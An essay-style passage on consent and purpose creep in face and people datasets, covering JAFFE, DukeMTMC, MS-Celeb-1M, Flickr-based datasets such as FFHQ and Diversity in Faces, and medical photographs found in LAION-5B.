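JAFFE, the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset, is much smaller, with 213 pictures of ten women. Michael Lyons, Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba made it in 1996 to test a mathematical model of how people perceive facial expressions. Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, writes that Kamachi recruited the volunteers in the psychology department of Kyushu University in Japan. Each woman watched her reflection in a pane in front of the camera and triggered the shutter herself. She posed happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral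 face, three or four times each. Sixty other women then rated how strongly each picture expressed each emotion.

The current terms on the dataset's repository page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997), allow only non-commercial scientific research and no more than ten sample images in scientific publications. The Cohn-Kanade dataset of facial expressions, later extended as CK+, has similar terms. FERET, JAFFE and Cohn-Kanade all prohibit redistribution, according to Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*. Users of FERET and Cohn-Kanade had to apply for access, whereas JAFFE's creators relied on an honour code for more than twenty years.

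### Training Humans, Making Faces and the essay

Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen opened the exhibition *Training Humans* at the Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan in September 2019. Document Journal's *the secret world of images not meant for human eyes* (2019) called it the first major photography exhibition devoted to training images. It showed samples from 17 datasets, mostly as print-outs, according to Apollo's *Trevor Paglen trains his sights on the rise of machine vision*. The selection began with CIA-funded face recognition research from 1963 and included police mugshots. More than a hundred pictures came from JAFFE. In January 2020, Crawford and Paglen held a smaller show, *Making Faces*, at the restaurant Maxim's in Paris, as part of a Prada event during haute couture week.

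Paglen writes in *Training Humans* that he and Crawford wanted to "open up the black boxes" and take these everyday images seriously. Their essay *Excavating AI*, published online to accompany the exhibition, argues that politics enters a dataset at every level, from the overall scheme of categories to the label on a single picture. Their first example is JAFFE, which labels a picture of a woman acting out anger in a laboratory as anger, as though a face reliably revealed a feeling. They then turn to ImageNet, where a child in sunglasses appears under "failure, loser". They wanted the public to see this sorting because developers were already building it into systems for hiring, education and airport security.

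### Lyons's argument

Lyons replied in 2020 as one of JAFFE's creators, and disclosed this. That gives Lyons a stake in the dispute, though also better knowledge than most critics of how the pictures came about. Lyons shares the exhibitors' hostility to surveillance, having briefly managed a team in a FERET competition before leaving the field in discomfort. The argument about consent runs as follows:

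1. Researchers must tell people how they will use and share their photographs, and people must agree voluntarily.
2. The creators of all three datasets obtained such consent, and that consent depended on the terms of use.
3. Someone who downloads a dataset has no power to change its terms.
4. An art show is not non-commercial scientific research, so the terms did not allow it.
5. Crawford and Paglen therefore needed permission from the people in the pictures, and needed it before the shows opened.

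The exhibitors disputed the fourth step. In a letter of August 2020, the Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research. Lyons points out that visitors bought tickets, that the museum bookshop sold a catalogue containing JAFFE images, and that the Paris event had celebrity guests and a Michelin-starred chef. The FERET volunteers had agreed to publication in reports on "this research", meaning the face recognition project they were taking part in. That agreement doesn't cover a gallery show about the politics of such projects, even if museums can charge for tickets without becoming businesses and artists can do research.

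The second step needs more care, because a user can break a dataset's terms without exceeding anyone's consent. A scientist who printed eleven JAFFE pictures in a journal article would break the limit of ten, but the women pictured would hardly have a new complaint. The terms are only evidence of what the subjects agreed to. That evidence is good for FERET, since the release form survives and the terms resemble it. For JAFFE, Lyons quotes no consent form, so readers have to rely on Lyons's account that the women's consent was tied to the terms. That account is plausible. A volunteer for a university perception study would expect scientists to look at her picture, and her consent would not readily cover display in a Milan gallery under any of the three accounts of scope in the previous section.

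In an interview with Gaia Tedone that Lyons quotes, Crawford explained that visitors to her exhibition with Paglen could have a face removed if they recognised themselves or someone they knew. She described this as giving people "a sense of agency that doesn't normally exist". Lyons answers that informed consent makes no sense after the fact. This is the strongest part of the critique, because although a right to withdraw is part of consent, it can only end a permission that somebody has already given. The offer also depended on the people pictured, or someone who knew them, visiting the exhibition, and women photographed at a Japanese university in 1996 were unlikely to visit a gallery in Milan.

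Lyons noticed how far the portraits had spread in August 2020, after both shows had closed. Visitors and professional photographers had posted pictures of the displays on social media and news sites. Getty Images was selling one that clearly showed the face of a JAFFE volunteer, by then a successful professional with a public profile. Lyons told her about it and reports that she was "shocked and dismayed". Getty took the photograph down after several days of emails and phone calls, but Lyons could not undo the rest of the spread. A television production company had also asked Lyons for permission to show JAFFE images in a Netflix documentary, and showed them even though Lyons did not give it.

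Lyons also accuses Crawford and Paglen of a double standard. They criticised IBM in their essay for using Flickr pictures of "unsuspecting people", but for about eleven months the essay's web icon was the face of a JAFFE volunteer, so anyone who shared the link on social media also shared her portrait.

### JAFFE's earlier change of use

Much of Lyons's criticism of the essay is about accuracy. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE's purpose was to help machine-learning systems recognise emotions. Lyons replies that the original study trained no such system and made no claim about what the women felt. Lyons also objects that the women were volunteers, not "models". The distinction matters for consent because a model usually expects the public to see the pictures. However, JAFFE's own web page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*, also uses the word, describing "10 Japanese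 female models".

Lyons is the better authority on the dataset's original purpose, but Lyons's history of JAFFE also describes an earlier change of use. The women had posed for a study of human perception. In 1997 Zhengyou Zhang, a computer vision researcher, suggested training a neural network to classify the pictures, and Lyons co-wrote the resulting paper. The creators also decided to share JAFFE with other scientists, and to Lyons's surprise it became a common benchmark for software that classifies expressions.

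Lyons does not say whether the women knew in 1996 that other laboratories would receive their portraits, or whether anyone asked them later. The benchmark studies complied with the terms of use and were closer to the original experiment than an art show was. But the dataset's creators wrote those terms, and their approval of a new use could not replace the women's. If the women agreed only to the Kyushu study, their portraits were used without their consent long before the exhibition.

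### The case for showing the pictures

Crawford and Paglen defend exhibiting the portraits without relying on consent. They want the public to examine training sets "because they are already used to examine us", and they don't want that discussion confined to academia. They also worry about datasets disappearing. In January 2019 about 1.2 million pictures of people in ImageNet became inaccessible, and Duke University, Microsoft and others withdrew datasets over the following months. Crawford and Paglen accept that removing access deals with the most obvious privacy violations, but existing copies stay in use, and outsiders can no longer trace a system's errors back to its training pictures. They leave open how researchers could study withdrawn datasets without prolonging the harm.

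They could also argue that their work had practical results. In a statement that The Art Newspaper (2019) printed, they welcomed the ImageNet team's announcement that it would remove half of the 1.5 million images in its categories for people. The timing suggests that publicity contributed to the decision, although the team had started taking pictures offline months before the exhibition opened.

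This is an argument for acting without the subjects' consent. If it is right, the exhibitors were justified in showing the portraits, but the volunteers still had not agreed, and they might deserve an apology or the removal of their pictures. Similarly, a campaigner who publishes someone's medical file to expose a careless hospital may have an excellent reason, but the patient has not consented.

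Lyons rules out such a justification, calling informed consent "essential and non-negotiable" whenever anyone uses human data. That seems too strict. A newspaper that discovered a secret police collection of faces might have to print part of it to be believed, and could hardly ask everyone in it first. But it should explain why readers needed to see those particular faces and why nothing less intrusive would have been enough.

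The exhibitors would struggle to justify showing the JAFFE portraits. Neither JAFFE nor FERET had vanished. Researchers can still request the FERET pictures by email, and NIST's *color FERET Database* refers people who first want to see examples to published papers. Members of the public can't easily get either dataset, so an exhibition reaches people whom a technical paper never would. The public has more reason to see FERET, because the Defense Department paid for it to help the police and intelligence services. JAFFE came from a small psychology experiment, and any public interest in it comes from what other people later did with the pictures.

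### The response to Lyons

Crawford and Paglen do not appear to have published a direct reply. The web icon had changed by the end of August 2020, possibly because Lyons had asked. In March 2021 Crawford and Paglen republished the essay almost unchanged for the Liverpool Biennial, an art festival. The journal *AI & Society* published another version that year, but Lyons found in the summer that the journal had taken it off its website.

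In November, *Correction to: Excavating AI* (Crawford and Paglen, 2021) reported that the journal's editor-in-chief had removed one figure because of "copyright and consent concerns", along with the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose. The notice does not describe the figure or mention the exhibitions. The decision was the editor's, and Crawford and Paglen do not say in the notice that they should have asked the volunteers. The web version of the essay still includes the disputed sentence.

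### Whether other pictures would have served

In their essay, Crawford and Paglen redacted the faces in a group of ImageNet pictures, and the labels were no less offensive. Masking would also have worked for much of what they wanted to show about FERET, such as its size, its rows of identical poses and its numbering of people. It suits JAFFE less well, because visitors need to see the face to judge whether a posed grimace looks like anger.

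The exhibitors could have asked the JAFFE volunteers for permission. There were only ten, all women, and Lyons reached at least one of them more than twenty years later. Lyons and colleagues could have forwarded a request without revealing any names, and the exhibitors could have shown only the women who agreed. Asking the FERET volunteers would have been harder because there were 1,199 of them and they had been promised confidentiality. Whoever held their names would have had to write to them, and many addresses would have been out of date. The exhibitors might still have been able to get permission from a small sample.

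Dataset creators can prepare sample pictures in advance by asking a few subjects whether others may show their faces. The University of Pennsylvania's *Disguised Faces Database Print & Electronic Publication Consent Form* separates this permission from consent to the study, and volunteers who refuse can still take part and be paid. Under the University of Notre Dame's *Permission for Use of the Image/Video Database* (2018), researchers may publish pictures only of specified people, and may not display any to the media. Subjects who gave permission may therefore have agreed only to appear in journals, and an exhibitor would need to ask them about a gallery. A few portraits convey the scale of a dataset poorly, but the exhibitor could fill the rest of the wall with masked pictures.

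The exhibitors could also have photographed new volunteers making the same seven faces. That would have suited their argument, since they wanted visitors to notice that the expressions were performed. Their own *ImageNet Roulette* came close to this. People uploaded a picture to the website, and a model trained on ImageNet's categories for people labeled it, often insultingly. The model still depended on pictures that ImageNet's creators had taken from the web without asking, but the only face displayed was the one the user had uploaded. Crawford and Paglen were talking about *ImageNet Roulette* when they told The Art Newspaper that their work had started "a long-overdue public conversation".

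## DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after their release

One of JAFFE's creators noticed when a gallery showed its volunteers' portraits, but a popular dataset can have hundreds of users, and its creators know few of them. DukeMTMC, a collection of campus surveillance video, and MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of "celebrity" faces, both came with terms that limited their use. Their creators retracted them in 2019, and researchers have since traced where many of the pictures went.

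### Filming at Duke University

One day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University set up eight cameras around campus and recorded 85 minutes of video on each. They chose a time when students would be walking between classes. The footage contained more than two million frames of about 2,000 students, according to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019). The researchers wanted to improve multi-camera tracking, in which software follows many people as they pass from one camera's view to another's. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study, and the team published the dataset in 2016.

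Michael Schoenfeld, a Duke vice president, told the newspaper that the university's institutional review board, which reviews research on people, had approved a study in a "defined indoor space", with the data available only on request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. The board investigated after press reports about the dataset, and the website went offline on 25 April 2019.

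Carlo Tomasi, the computer science professor who supervised the work, apologised in a letter to the student paper, The Duke Chronicle (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019). He had believed that the project followed the board's guidelines, but accepted that it departed from them by recording outdoors and releasing the data "without protections". He did not blame the board or the students on the team.

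### Whether a poster can obtain consent

Tomasi's team had put posters at every entrance to the recording area. The posters described the research and its goals and gave an email address and phone number for anyone who wanted their data erased, but nobody got in touch.

A notice can sometimes be enough to establish consent. If a laboratory puts a sign on the door of one room saying that anyone who enters agrees to be filmed for a tracking study, a visitor who reads it and chooses to enter without needing to has given reasonable evidence of agreeing. The students at Duke, however, were on their way to class. Some may not have seen a poster, and those who did may have had to take a detour or arrive late to avoid the cameras. On Dougherty's evidential account, walking to a lecture is poor evidence of consent, because it mostly shows that the student wants to get there. On accounts that require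 an intention to permit something, a student who never saw the poster did not consent either.

The students may have sent no erasure requests because they all approved, or because hardly any of them read the posters or thought the filming worth an email. The team could have found out which by stopping a few dozen students and asking what the posters said. An offer of erasure, like the offer to remove faces from the Milan exhibition, only lets people withdraw permission they have already given.

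Any students who read a poster, understood it and carried on agreed at most to the research it described. Unless the poster also said that anyone in the world could download the video, they had no reason to expect that anyone would use it except the researchers and perhaps a few colleagues. Filming outdoors weakened any consent the posters could obtain, and releasing the video publicly went beyond that consent.

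### The later users of the Duke video

Chinese researchers used DukeMTMC the most, with 143 verified citations against 57 from the United States, according to figures The Duke Chronicle took from a project by the researcher Adam Harvey and the technologist Jules LaPlace. *Duke MTMC Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists papers from the companies SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and CloudWalk and from two Chinese military institutions, as well as work by Microsoft and work that the US Department of Homeland Security supported or carried out. Several of the Chinese companies supplied police with systems for tracking Uyghurs. The papers do not prove that the Duke video helped build those systems, and Schoenfeld admitted that the university has "no way of knowing" what people did with the video.

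Harvey argues that these uses "align perfectly" with the creators' stated aim of advancing multi-camera tracking, which would mean they are not purpose creep, the gradual spread of data to uses beyond the one first stated. The creators' 2017 follow-up paper mentioned surveillance and security applications. Tomasi replied to the press coverage that the team had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in anyone's identity. Harvey and Tomasi can both be right, because software can follow a person from camera to camera without identifying them. But a stated aim of "tracking" excludes very little. It covers tracking by police, which a student who read a poster about analysing motion in video would be unlikely to have thought of.

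Some derivatives were made for a different task than the original dataset. QMUL-SurvFace, a face recognition dataset, includes people from the Duke video, and a company that supplies police forces paid for part of it. Princeton CITP notes that derivatives can enable questionable research even when the original creators collected their data responsibly.

A review board might not have prevented this. *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* points out that, under US rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Duke's board could insist on an indoor room and controlled access, but it was not supposed to consider whether better tracking would help a police state. The students could therefore have learned little about that risk from the board's approval.

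### Microsoft's list of celebrities

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) ranked the real people in Freebase, a public database of facts about people and things, by how often they appeared on the web, and kept the top million. Microsoft then released about ten million pictures of the top 100,000, along with all one million names. The researchers did not ask the people pictured for permission. They argued that recognising celebrities "represents public interest", and listed image search, captioning and news video analysis as applications. They also chose celebrities because pictures of popular people would be easier to collect and redistribute.

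Frequent appearance on the web is a loose test of celebrity, because journalists, academics and campaigners need to be visible online to do their jobs. Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, counted 69,219 pictures of 798 journalists in MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset also had 104 pictures of Laura Poitras, who makes films about surveillance, and 107 of the security expert Bruce Schneier. Trevor Paglen, who exhibited the JAFFE portraits, was on the list of names, but the dataset had no pictures of him.

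People whom MS-Celeb-1M listed only by name had little protection, because Microsoft released the names so that researchers could collect more pictures. Researchers at a joint laboratory of SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the names as search terms and gathered about seven million pictures of another 285,000 people. Microsoft offered to remove celebrities who objected, but it could not remove pictures that other people had collected using its list.

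Even a film star's fame does not imply consent to every use of their photographs. An actor who poses at a premiere agrees to be photographed and expects newspapers to print the pictures, but that does not include agreeing to let them be used to train software to pick the actor out of a crowd.

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited users from distributing the dataset or derivatives of it. In 2017, however, Microsoft ran a competition on the dataset, and the Beijing company OrionStar won it and advertised the result. Harvey cites this, along with papers from Huawei, Hitachi, IBM and others, as evidence of commercial use. A company's laboratory can do research without selling anything, so some of these papers may have complied with the licence. But *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020)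 observes that such findings are hard to separate from a company's products. A non-commercial restriction also does not exclude military users. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology used the pictures in a paper they wrote with researchers from Microsoft's Asian laboratory.

### 946 papers and 41 derivatives

Harvey and LaPlace looked for troubling users, so their lists can't show what users typically did. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied use more systematically in *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship*. From 54 widely cited datasets of faces and people, they chose Labeled Faces in the Wild because it had been cited often over a long period, and DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M because they were the most cited of the retracted datasets. In December 2020 they gathered the papers that cited each dataset or its main derivatives. They sampled a fifth of these papers,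 up to 400 per dataset, and spread the sample across years of publication. One of them read all 946 sampled papers and recorded which dataset, if any, each had used.

Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three datasets: 35 new datasets and six families of trained models. Of the 41, 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical questions. One added masks to the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild so that developers could train systems to recognize people with covered faces. Seven derivatives added labels for personal attributes. Four of these labeled gender, three labeled race or ethnicity, and two labeled other attributes such as attractiveness. Ten others only cleaned, cropped or aligned pictures, but Peng and colleagues point out that cleaning can change the balance of groups in a dataset.

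Derivatives also take little work to make. DukeMTMC-ReID consists of pictures of individual pedestrians, cut from the Duke video using labels that the original team had already made. It was built for person re-identification, which means finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras, and researchers used it far more than the original. Someone who wants data for a doubtful purpose may therefore need only a few days of programming, whereas the original team needed cameras, permission and paid annotators.

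A dataset's use can also change while its pictures stay the same. When Labeled Faces in the Wild came out in 2007, face recognition was too poor for most products. Only three of the 38 results added to its website before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In 2019 the creators added a disclaimer that nobody should use the dataset to conclude that an algorithm was suitable for commercial purposes. They had issued no licence in 2007, and the disclaimer had no legal force.

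### Use after retraction

Microsoft told the Financial Times that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". In BusinessDay's version of the report, Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, thought it more likely that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European data protection law. Neither Microsoft nor Duke asked users to delete their copies. Tomasi's apology appeared in a student newspaper, but people looking for DukeMTMC found only a dead link.

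MS-Celeb-1M reappeared in June 2019 on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers, and people in at least nine countries had soon downloaded it. The licence and terms fields in the site's entry for the dataset are blank. That autumn, Imperial College London and the InsightFace project used a cropped version in a competition, with prize money from Huawei. Microsoft's own researchers used the pictures in a paper that November and released a smaller version of the dataset with it, according to Harvey. Harvey and LaPlace call such copies "runaway data", meaning data that remain available from other sources whatever the creator does.

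Peng and colleagues counted how often the papers in their sample from 2020, the year after the retractions, still used each dataset:

| What the 2020 papers used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model trained on the dataset | 0 | 26 |
| Total | 73 | 54 |

The sample covered a fifth of the papers, so the full totals were probably around 365 uses of DukeMTMC and 270 of MS-Celeb-1M. Removing the original DukeMTMC dataset had almost ended direct use of it, but 63 of the 73 sampled uses were through DukeMTMC-ReID, which anyone could still download. Almost half of the sampled uses of MS-Celeb-1M involved only models already trained on its images.

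Some papers in the count from 2020 must have reported experiments done before the retractions, so not every use shows a researcher ignoring one. The study also missed derivatives that nobody had listed and all use outside published research, including most commercial products. In 42 papers, the coder could not tell which dataset the researchers had used. The three datasets were unusually popular, so the results can't be applied to an obscure one. None of this affects the main finding that many researchers kept publishing work with these pictures.

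Clearer retractions might help. Tiny Images, a dataset of 80 million small pictures, was withdrawn in June 2020 over offensive labels, and its creators asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Scheuerman and colleagues found 148 papers citing it in 2020 and 145 in 2021. Over the same two years, citations rose from 405 to 552 for DukeMTMC and from 337 to 394 for MS-Celeb-1M. This is weak evidence, because a paper may cite a dataset only to criticise it, and Tiny Images was much older. But some users seemed unsure what the 2019 retractions meant. People asked on Reddit where they could still get the data, and two of them mentioned the privacy investigations when they asked.

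### Licence terms on trained models

Dataset creators often rely on a licence to pass their limits on to later users. Peng and colleagues found that all four DukeMTMC derivative datasets that they could check kept the original ban on commercial use, compared with four of the seven for MS-Celeb-1M. The difference may come from the wording. Duke's licence required anyone who shared a derivative to use the same terms, while Microsoft's prohibited sharing derivatives at all, so it set no terms for derivatives that people shared anyway. Microsoft's licence also disappeared from the web along with the dataset.

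The non-commercial term was missing far more often from trained models. The researchers found 21 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. Only three kept the term, nine had licences that allow commercial use, and nine had no licence. A missing licence does not permit commercial use, but a developer who downloads such a model sees no sign that Microsoft prohibited it.

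It was unclear whether a dataset's licence applied to models trained on it. In 14 online discussions about this, mostly concerning ImageNet, some developers admitted that people ignored the question. One said everyone assumes the licence does not cover the model because it would be extremely inconvenient if it did. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, called the issue "a subjective matter of comfort". Peng and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as tentative and anecdotal. They recommend that licences state whether their limits apply to trained models, and that creators of derivatives ask permission unless their plan falls into a category approved in advance.

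A person pictured in a dataset has even less control over how it is used than the dataset's creator. The licence is an agreement between the creator and the user, so when a company ignores it, the creator can complain, but the person pictured may have no standing to do so. Better terms would help that person only if the creator matched them to what the person agreed to and enforced them.

### Where a person loses track of a picture

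Scheuerman and colleagues considered the problem from the point of view of the people photographed. They listed 2,227 computer vision datasets and took a sample of 125, made up of the ten most cited, 27 from earlier projects and 88 chosen at random. Four researchers read each dataset's paper, website and, where necessary, its files, and noted how the creators had collected, licensed and released the pictures. They settled disagreements through discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. Because 37 of the datasets were chosen deliberately, the study's percentages describe the sample better than the field as a whole.

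If the wedding guest Jordan photographed wanted to find out where the picture went, the guest would first have trouble knowing where to look. The creators of 24 datasets gave a source no more precise than "the Internet", and some gave none. Exposing.ai, Harvey's website, lets people search several datasets by Flickr username, so Jordan can use it but the guest, who has no account, cannot.

A guest who does find the picture would then have difficulty getting it removed. Only three of the 125 datasets had a removal procedure. Two were for copyright holders, in this case Jordan, and one was for the people pictured. Removal from that last dataset would not affect its derivatives. In the sample, 22 datasets took pictures from earlier datasets, and only three of their creators discussed the source's terms. A creator who doesn't mention those terms is unlikely to check later whether anyone has withdrawn.

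Retraction would not necessarily tell the guest anything either. Five of the datasets had been withdrawn. One, which contained faces of transgender people from their YouTube videos, disappeared after public criticism without a statement from its creators. MegaFace's creators explained that its challenge had served its purpose and that running the servers took time and money. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that people need awareness before they can have control, and suggest that creators publish who has obtained a dataset, for what purpose, and which derivatives exist. This would burden creators, but it would make later retractions more effective because the creators would know whom to contact.

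### Whether inclusion makes a person easier to recognise

Adding one picture of a person to a dataset of ten million could still harm that person if a system recognises people better after training on their faces. Dulhanty and Wong tested whether this happens with ArcFace, a leading open-source face recognition model. Others had trained it on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with about 5.2 million pictures of 93,431 people.

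The researchers used another dataset, VGGFace2, to select 1,000 people whose names appeared in the training data and 1,000 whose names did not. Half of each group were women, and each person had 50 photographs. The researchers placed one photograph of a person among about a million pictures of other people, then searched for it using each of that person's other 49 photographs. Repeating this for every photograph produced 2.45 million searches per group.

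The model ranked the right picture first in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and 75.73% for people outside it, a gap of about four percentage points. The gap was similar for whether the right picture appeared in the top ten (90.82% against 86.58%). Most of the gap in first-place accuracy came from searches for women, where accuracy was 80.93% for those in the training data and 74.17% for those outside it. For men, it was 78.50% and 77.30%.

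The experiment compares people in the training data with people outside it, but did not assign them to these groups at random. Those in the training data may have been more famous, with clearer photographs online. The two datasets could also share some pictures, as Dulhanty and Wong do not report removing duplicates, and this would make people in the training data look easier to recognise. Errors in matching names could have the opposite effect by placing people in the wrong group. Dulhanty and Wong tested only one model and had no labels for skin type. The result suggests that being in the training data makes a person modestly easier to recognise, though the size of the effect may differ for newer models.

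The model found people it had never been trained on in about three searches out of four. Someone who keeps their face out of every dataset can therefore still be recognised by systems trained on other people's faces. The main concern for people in the images may be that their photographs help build a tool that can be used on anyone, including people who had no say in it.

Dulhanty and Wong knew that Microsoft had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M, but they used a derivative of it because they wanted to test a realistic system. Many of the people pictured might welcome this use, though nobody asked them about it either.

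### Withdrawn datasets in 2025 and 2026

These counts describe the first years after the retractions, but researchers still use the datasets. *MSConv* (2025), which proposes a face recognition method, trained its models on MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.1 million pictures, and describes it as widely used in recent years. The review *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) includes a model trained on MS1MV2, another version of the dataset, in its table of results. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) still describes MegaFace as "publicly available", six years after its creators shut it down.

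Some newer work tries to protect people. *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025) presents a way to make a model worse at finding chosen people, and tests it partly on VGGFace2, another withdrawn dataset. *How Private is Private?* (2026) compares methods for hiding people's identities in photographs, using MS1MV2 and MegaFace. Its authors acknowledge that the original creators collected the pictures without individual consent, and they restrict their own release to research and prohibit using it to re-identify anyone.

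They also write that the licences of their source datasets permit "derivative processing" and do not forbid sharing lists of files and identities. That may be true of MS1MV2's own terms, but Microsoft's licence for the original pictures prohibited distributing derivatives, and MS1MV2 is a derivative. A researcher who checks only the most recent licence can comply with it in good faith without learning of the earlier restriction.

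Such papers show that the datasets are still used, but not how widely. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 count for 2025 or 2026. There is also no good public evidence that GitHub or Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, now checks whether uploads respect the terms of the datasets behind them. It seems mostly up to individual researchers to find those terms and decide whether to follow them.

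## Flickr portraits and patients' photographs collected from the web

Students at Duke could have read a poster about the filming, but people whose pictures are scraped from the web into a dataset usually get no notice. They posed for a friend, put a family album online or let a doctor photograph them, and years later a stranger copied the picture. Many had agreed to something, such as being photographed or having the picture on a website, and defenders of scraped datasets often treat that earlier agreement as enough to cover the dataset.

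### What a Creative Commons licence covers

MegaFace, IBM's Diversity in Faces and NVIDIA's FFHQ all consist of Flickr pictures whose photographers had chosen Creative Commons licences. Such a licence lets anyone copy the picture, on conditions that the photographer selects from a short list. Users may have to credit the photographer, avoid commercial use, leave the picture unaltered, or share anything they make from it under the same licence. *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (Harvey, 2022) reports that at most 2.3% of Flickr's pictures had such a licence in February 2022, and that about 63% of those licences ruled out commercial use.

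A photographer has no authority to consent for the person in the picture. A wedding photographer can license a picture of a guest, but the guest keeps any claims over the use of their own face.

A selfie is a harder case, since the photographer and the subject are the same person. The licence on a self-portrait posted online is good evidence that the person would be happy to see it in a magazine article. It is much weaker evidence that they would let a company measure their face to train a recognition system, because the licence options they chose from covered copying and credit, not face recognition.

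Dataset creators have often overlooked this limit. In 2014 researchers from Yahoo and several other organisations released YFCC100M, a text file with the addresses and licences of about 99 million Flickr pictures and some videos. They described it as "free and legal to use", which became "free and legal for all" in a journal headline. Harvey argues that the phrase misled later creators, who took a picture's presence in YFCC100M as proof that they could use it for anything.

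MegaFace, drawn from YFCC100M, has 3,311,471 pictures, which Harvey traced to 48,383 Flickr accounts. The licences for 69% of the pictures, almost 2.3 million, barred commercial use. All the licences required credit, which MegaFace did not give. Records that a New York Times reporter obtained show that Alibaba, Google, Huawei, Hikvision and many other companies asked to download the dataset.

The 69% is not a count of proven breaches. A company can request a dataset without using it commercially, and Harvey concedes that training a commercial face recognition system may not break the non-commercial condition. Ryan Merkley, then head of Creative Commons, pointed out in 2019 that fair use, an exception in American copyright law, can allow copying regardless of the licence. Creative Commons later added that where copyright does apply, anyone distributing licensed pictures in a dataset must follow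 the licence conditions. The figure is better evidence of what photographers wanted, but neither it nor the other 31% shows what the people in the photographs wanted.

Following the licences more closely could even make things worse for those people. Giving credit often means publishing the uploader's real name, and Harvey notes that a name beside a face and its measurements makes a person easier to identify. The risk is greatest for self-portraits, but the name of a parent who uploaded a family album would also be a strong clue.

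### IBM's defence of Diversity in Faces

IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019. It covered about a million faces from YFCC100M and added measurements of facial features, skin colour and symmetry, with labels for age and gender. IBM wanted to help researchers correct a bias in existing datasets, which contained mostly photographs of light-skinned men. In March, NBC News reported that IBM had not asked the photographers or the people pictured for permission.

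Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reports that many photographers said they had never imagined such a use. One of them, a public relations executive, said that "none of the people I photographed had any idea", in the NBC report that Make Tech Easier quotes. The most common tags on the pictures included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends", so a large share probably came from private occasions.

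IBM answered that the project would make face recognition more accurate and was for research, not commercial use. A spokesman added that only verified researchers could get the dataset and that individuals could opt out. The blog HealthBlawg went further in *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019), complaining that NBC had exaggerated, since IBM's pictures were licensed, "not scraped". They were both, because IBM downloaded them from the web in bulk after checking that each had a Creative Commons licence. Pointing to the licence is a reasonable response to a photographer who had allowed this kind of reuse, but not to someone who was merely in the picture, such as the wedding guest.

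The strongest part of IBM's defence is its aim of reducing bias. Face recognition that fails more often on darker skin can lead to wrongful accusations, and some of the people pictured might gladly have helped to fix it. Others might have refused, with equally good reason, because a more accurate system is also better at tracking people like them. IBM would have had to ask them to find out which view they held.

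The opt-out did little to make up for this. IBM sent the dataset only to research teams, so the people pictured could not look through it. Robitzki's *Finders Keepers* relays NBC's account of a photographer who had more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset and got IBM to delete four. Restricting access was a sensible protection against misuse, but IBM could have kept the restriction and offered a search page that told people only whether their pictures were included. IBM stopped distributing the dataset in 2019 and later faced a lawsuit in Illinois.

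### Opting out of FFHQ

NVIDIA made FFHQ in 2019 for research on generating faces, and offered a search page. The dataset has 70,000 faces cropped from 67,646 Flickr pictures. According to *FFHQ Dataset* (Harvey, 2023), a person who wants a picture removed must delete it from their Flickr account or make it private, and then email NVIDIA with their username. NVIDIA may then remove the picture from its own copy.

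People who have never heard of FFHQ won't take the first step towards having their picture removed, and those who appear in someone else's album need the account holder to hide it. Many of the faces belong to children, with about 12,600 labelled as 18 or under in a derivative of FFHQ. The youngest did not choose the licence for their photographs and cannot write to NVIDIA themselves.

Deleting a picture from Flickr does not remove it from FFHQ, because NVIDIA distributes its own copies. By August 2023, 7,734 of the pictures had disappeared from Flickr or become private, up from 3,262 in 2019, but all of them remained in the dataset. Some of their owners may have closed an old account. Others presumably no longer wanted the picture in public and thought deleting it was enough.

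Harvey reported in 2022 that NVIDIA had not removed any pictures and did not reply when asked whether anyone had opted out. Even if nobody had, that would not show that people were content, any more than the lack of emails to the Duke researchers did. NVIDIA could have learned more by contacting the owners of the 14,522 Flickr accounts that the pictures came from, which is a manageable number for a large company. Many of those photographers could have passed the message on to the people pictured.

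Even a successful removal request affects only NVIDIA's copy of FFHQ. In March 2022 the company added a note advising against using the dataset for face recognition, but copies had already spread widely. Other researchers have used it for tasks such as recognising people in masks from their eyes and foreheads.

### A patient's photographs in LAION-5B

The Flickr photographers had at least put their pictures online themselves. In September 2022, a Californian artist who uses the name Lapine found that LAION-5B included photographs of her that she had never published. LAION-5B is an index of about five billion web pictures and their captions, which the German non-profit LAION released that year. Developers have used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Lapine's doctor took the photographs in 2013, according to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos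 in popular AI training data set* (2022). Biometric Update's *Private medical record photos spotted in biometrics training dataset* reports that there were two photographs, taken after procedures for a rare genetic disorder.

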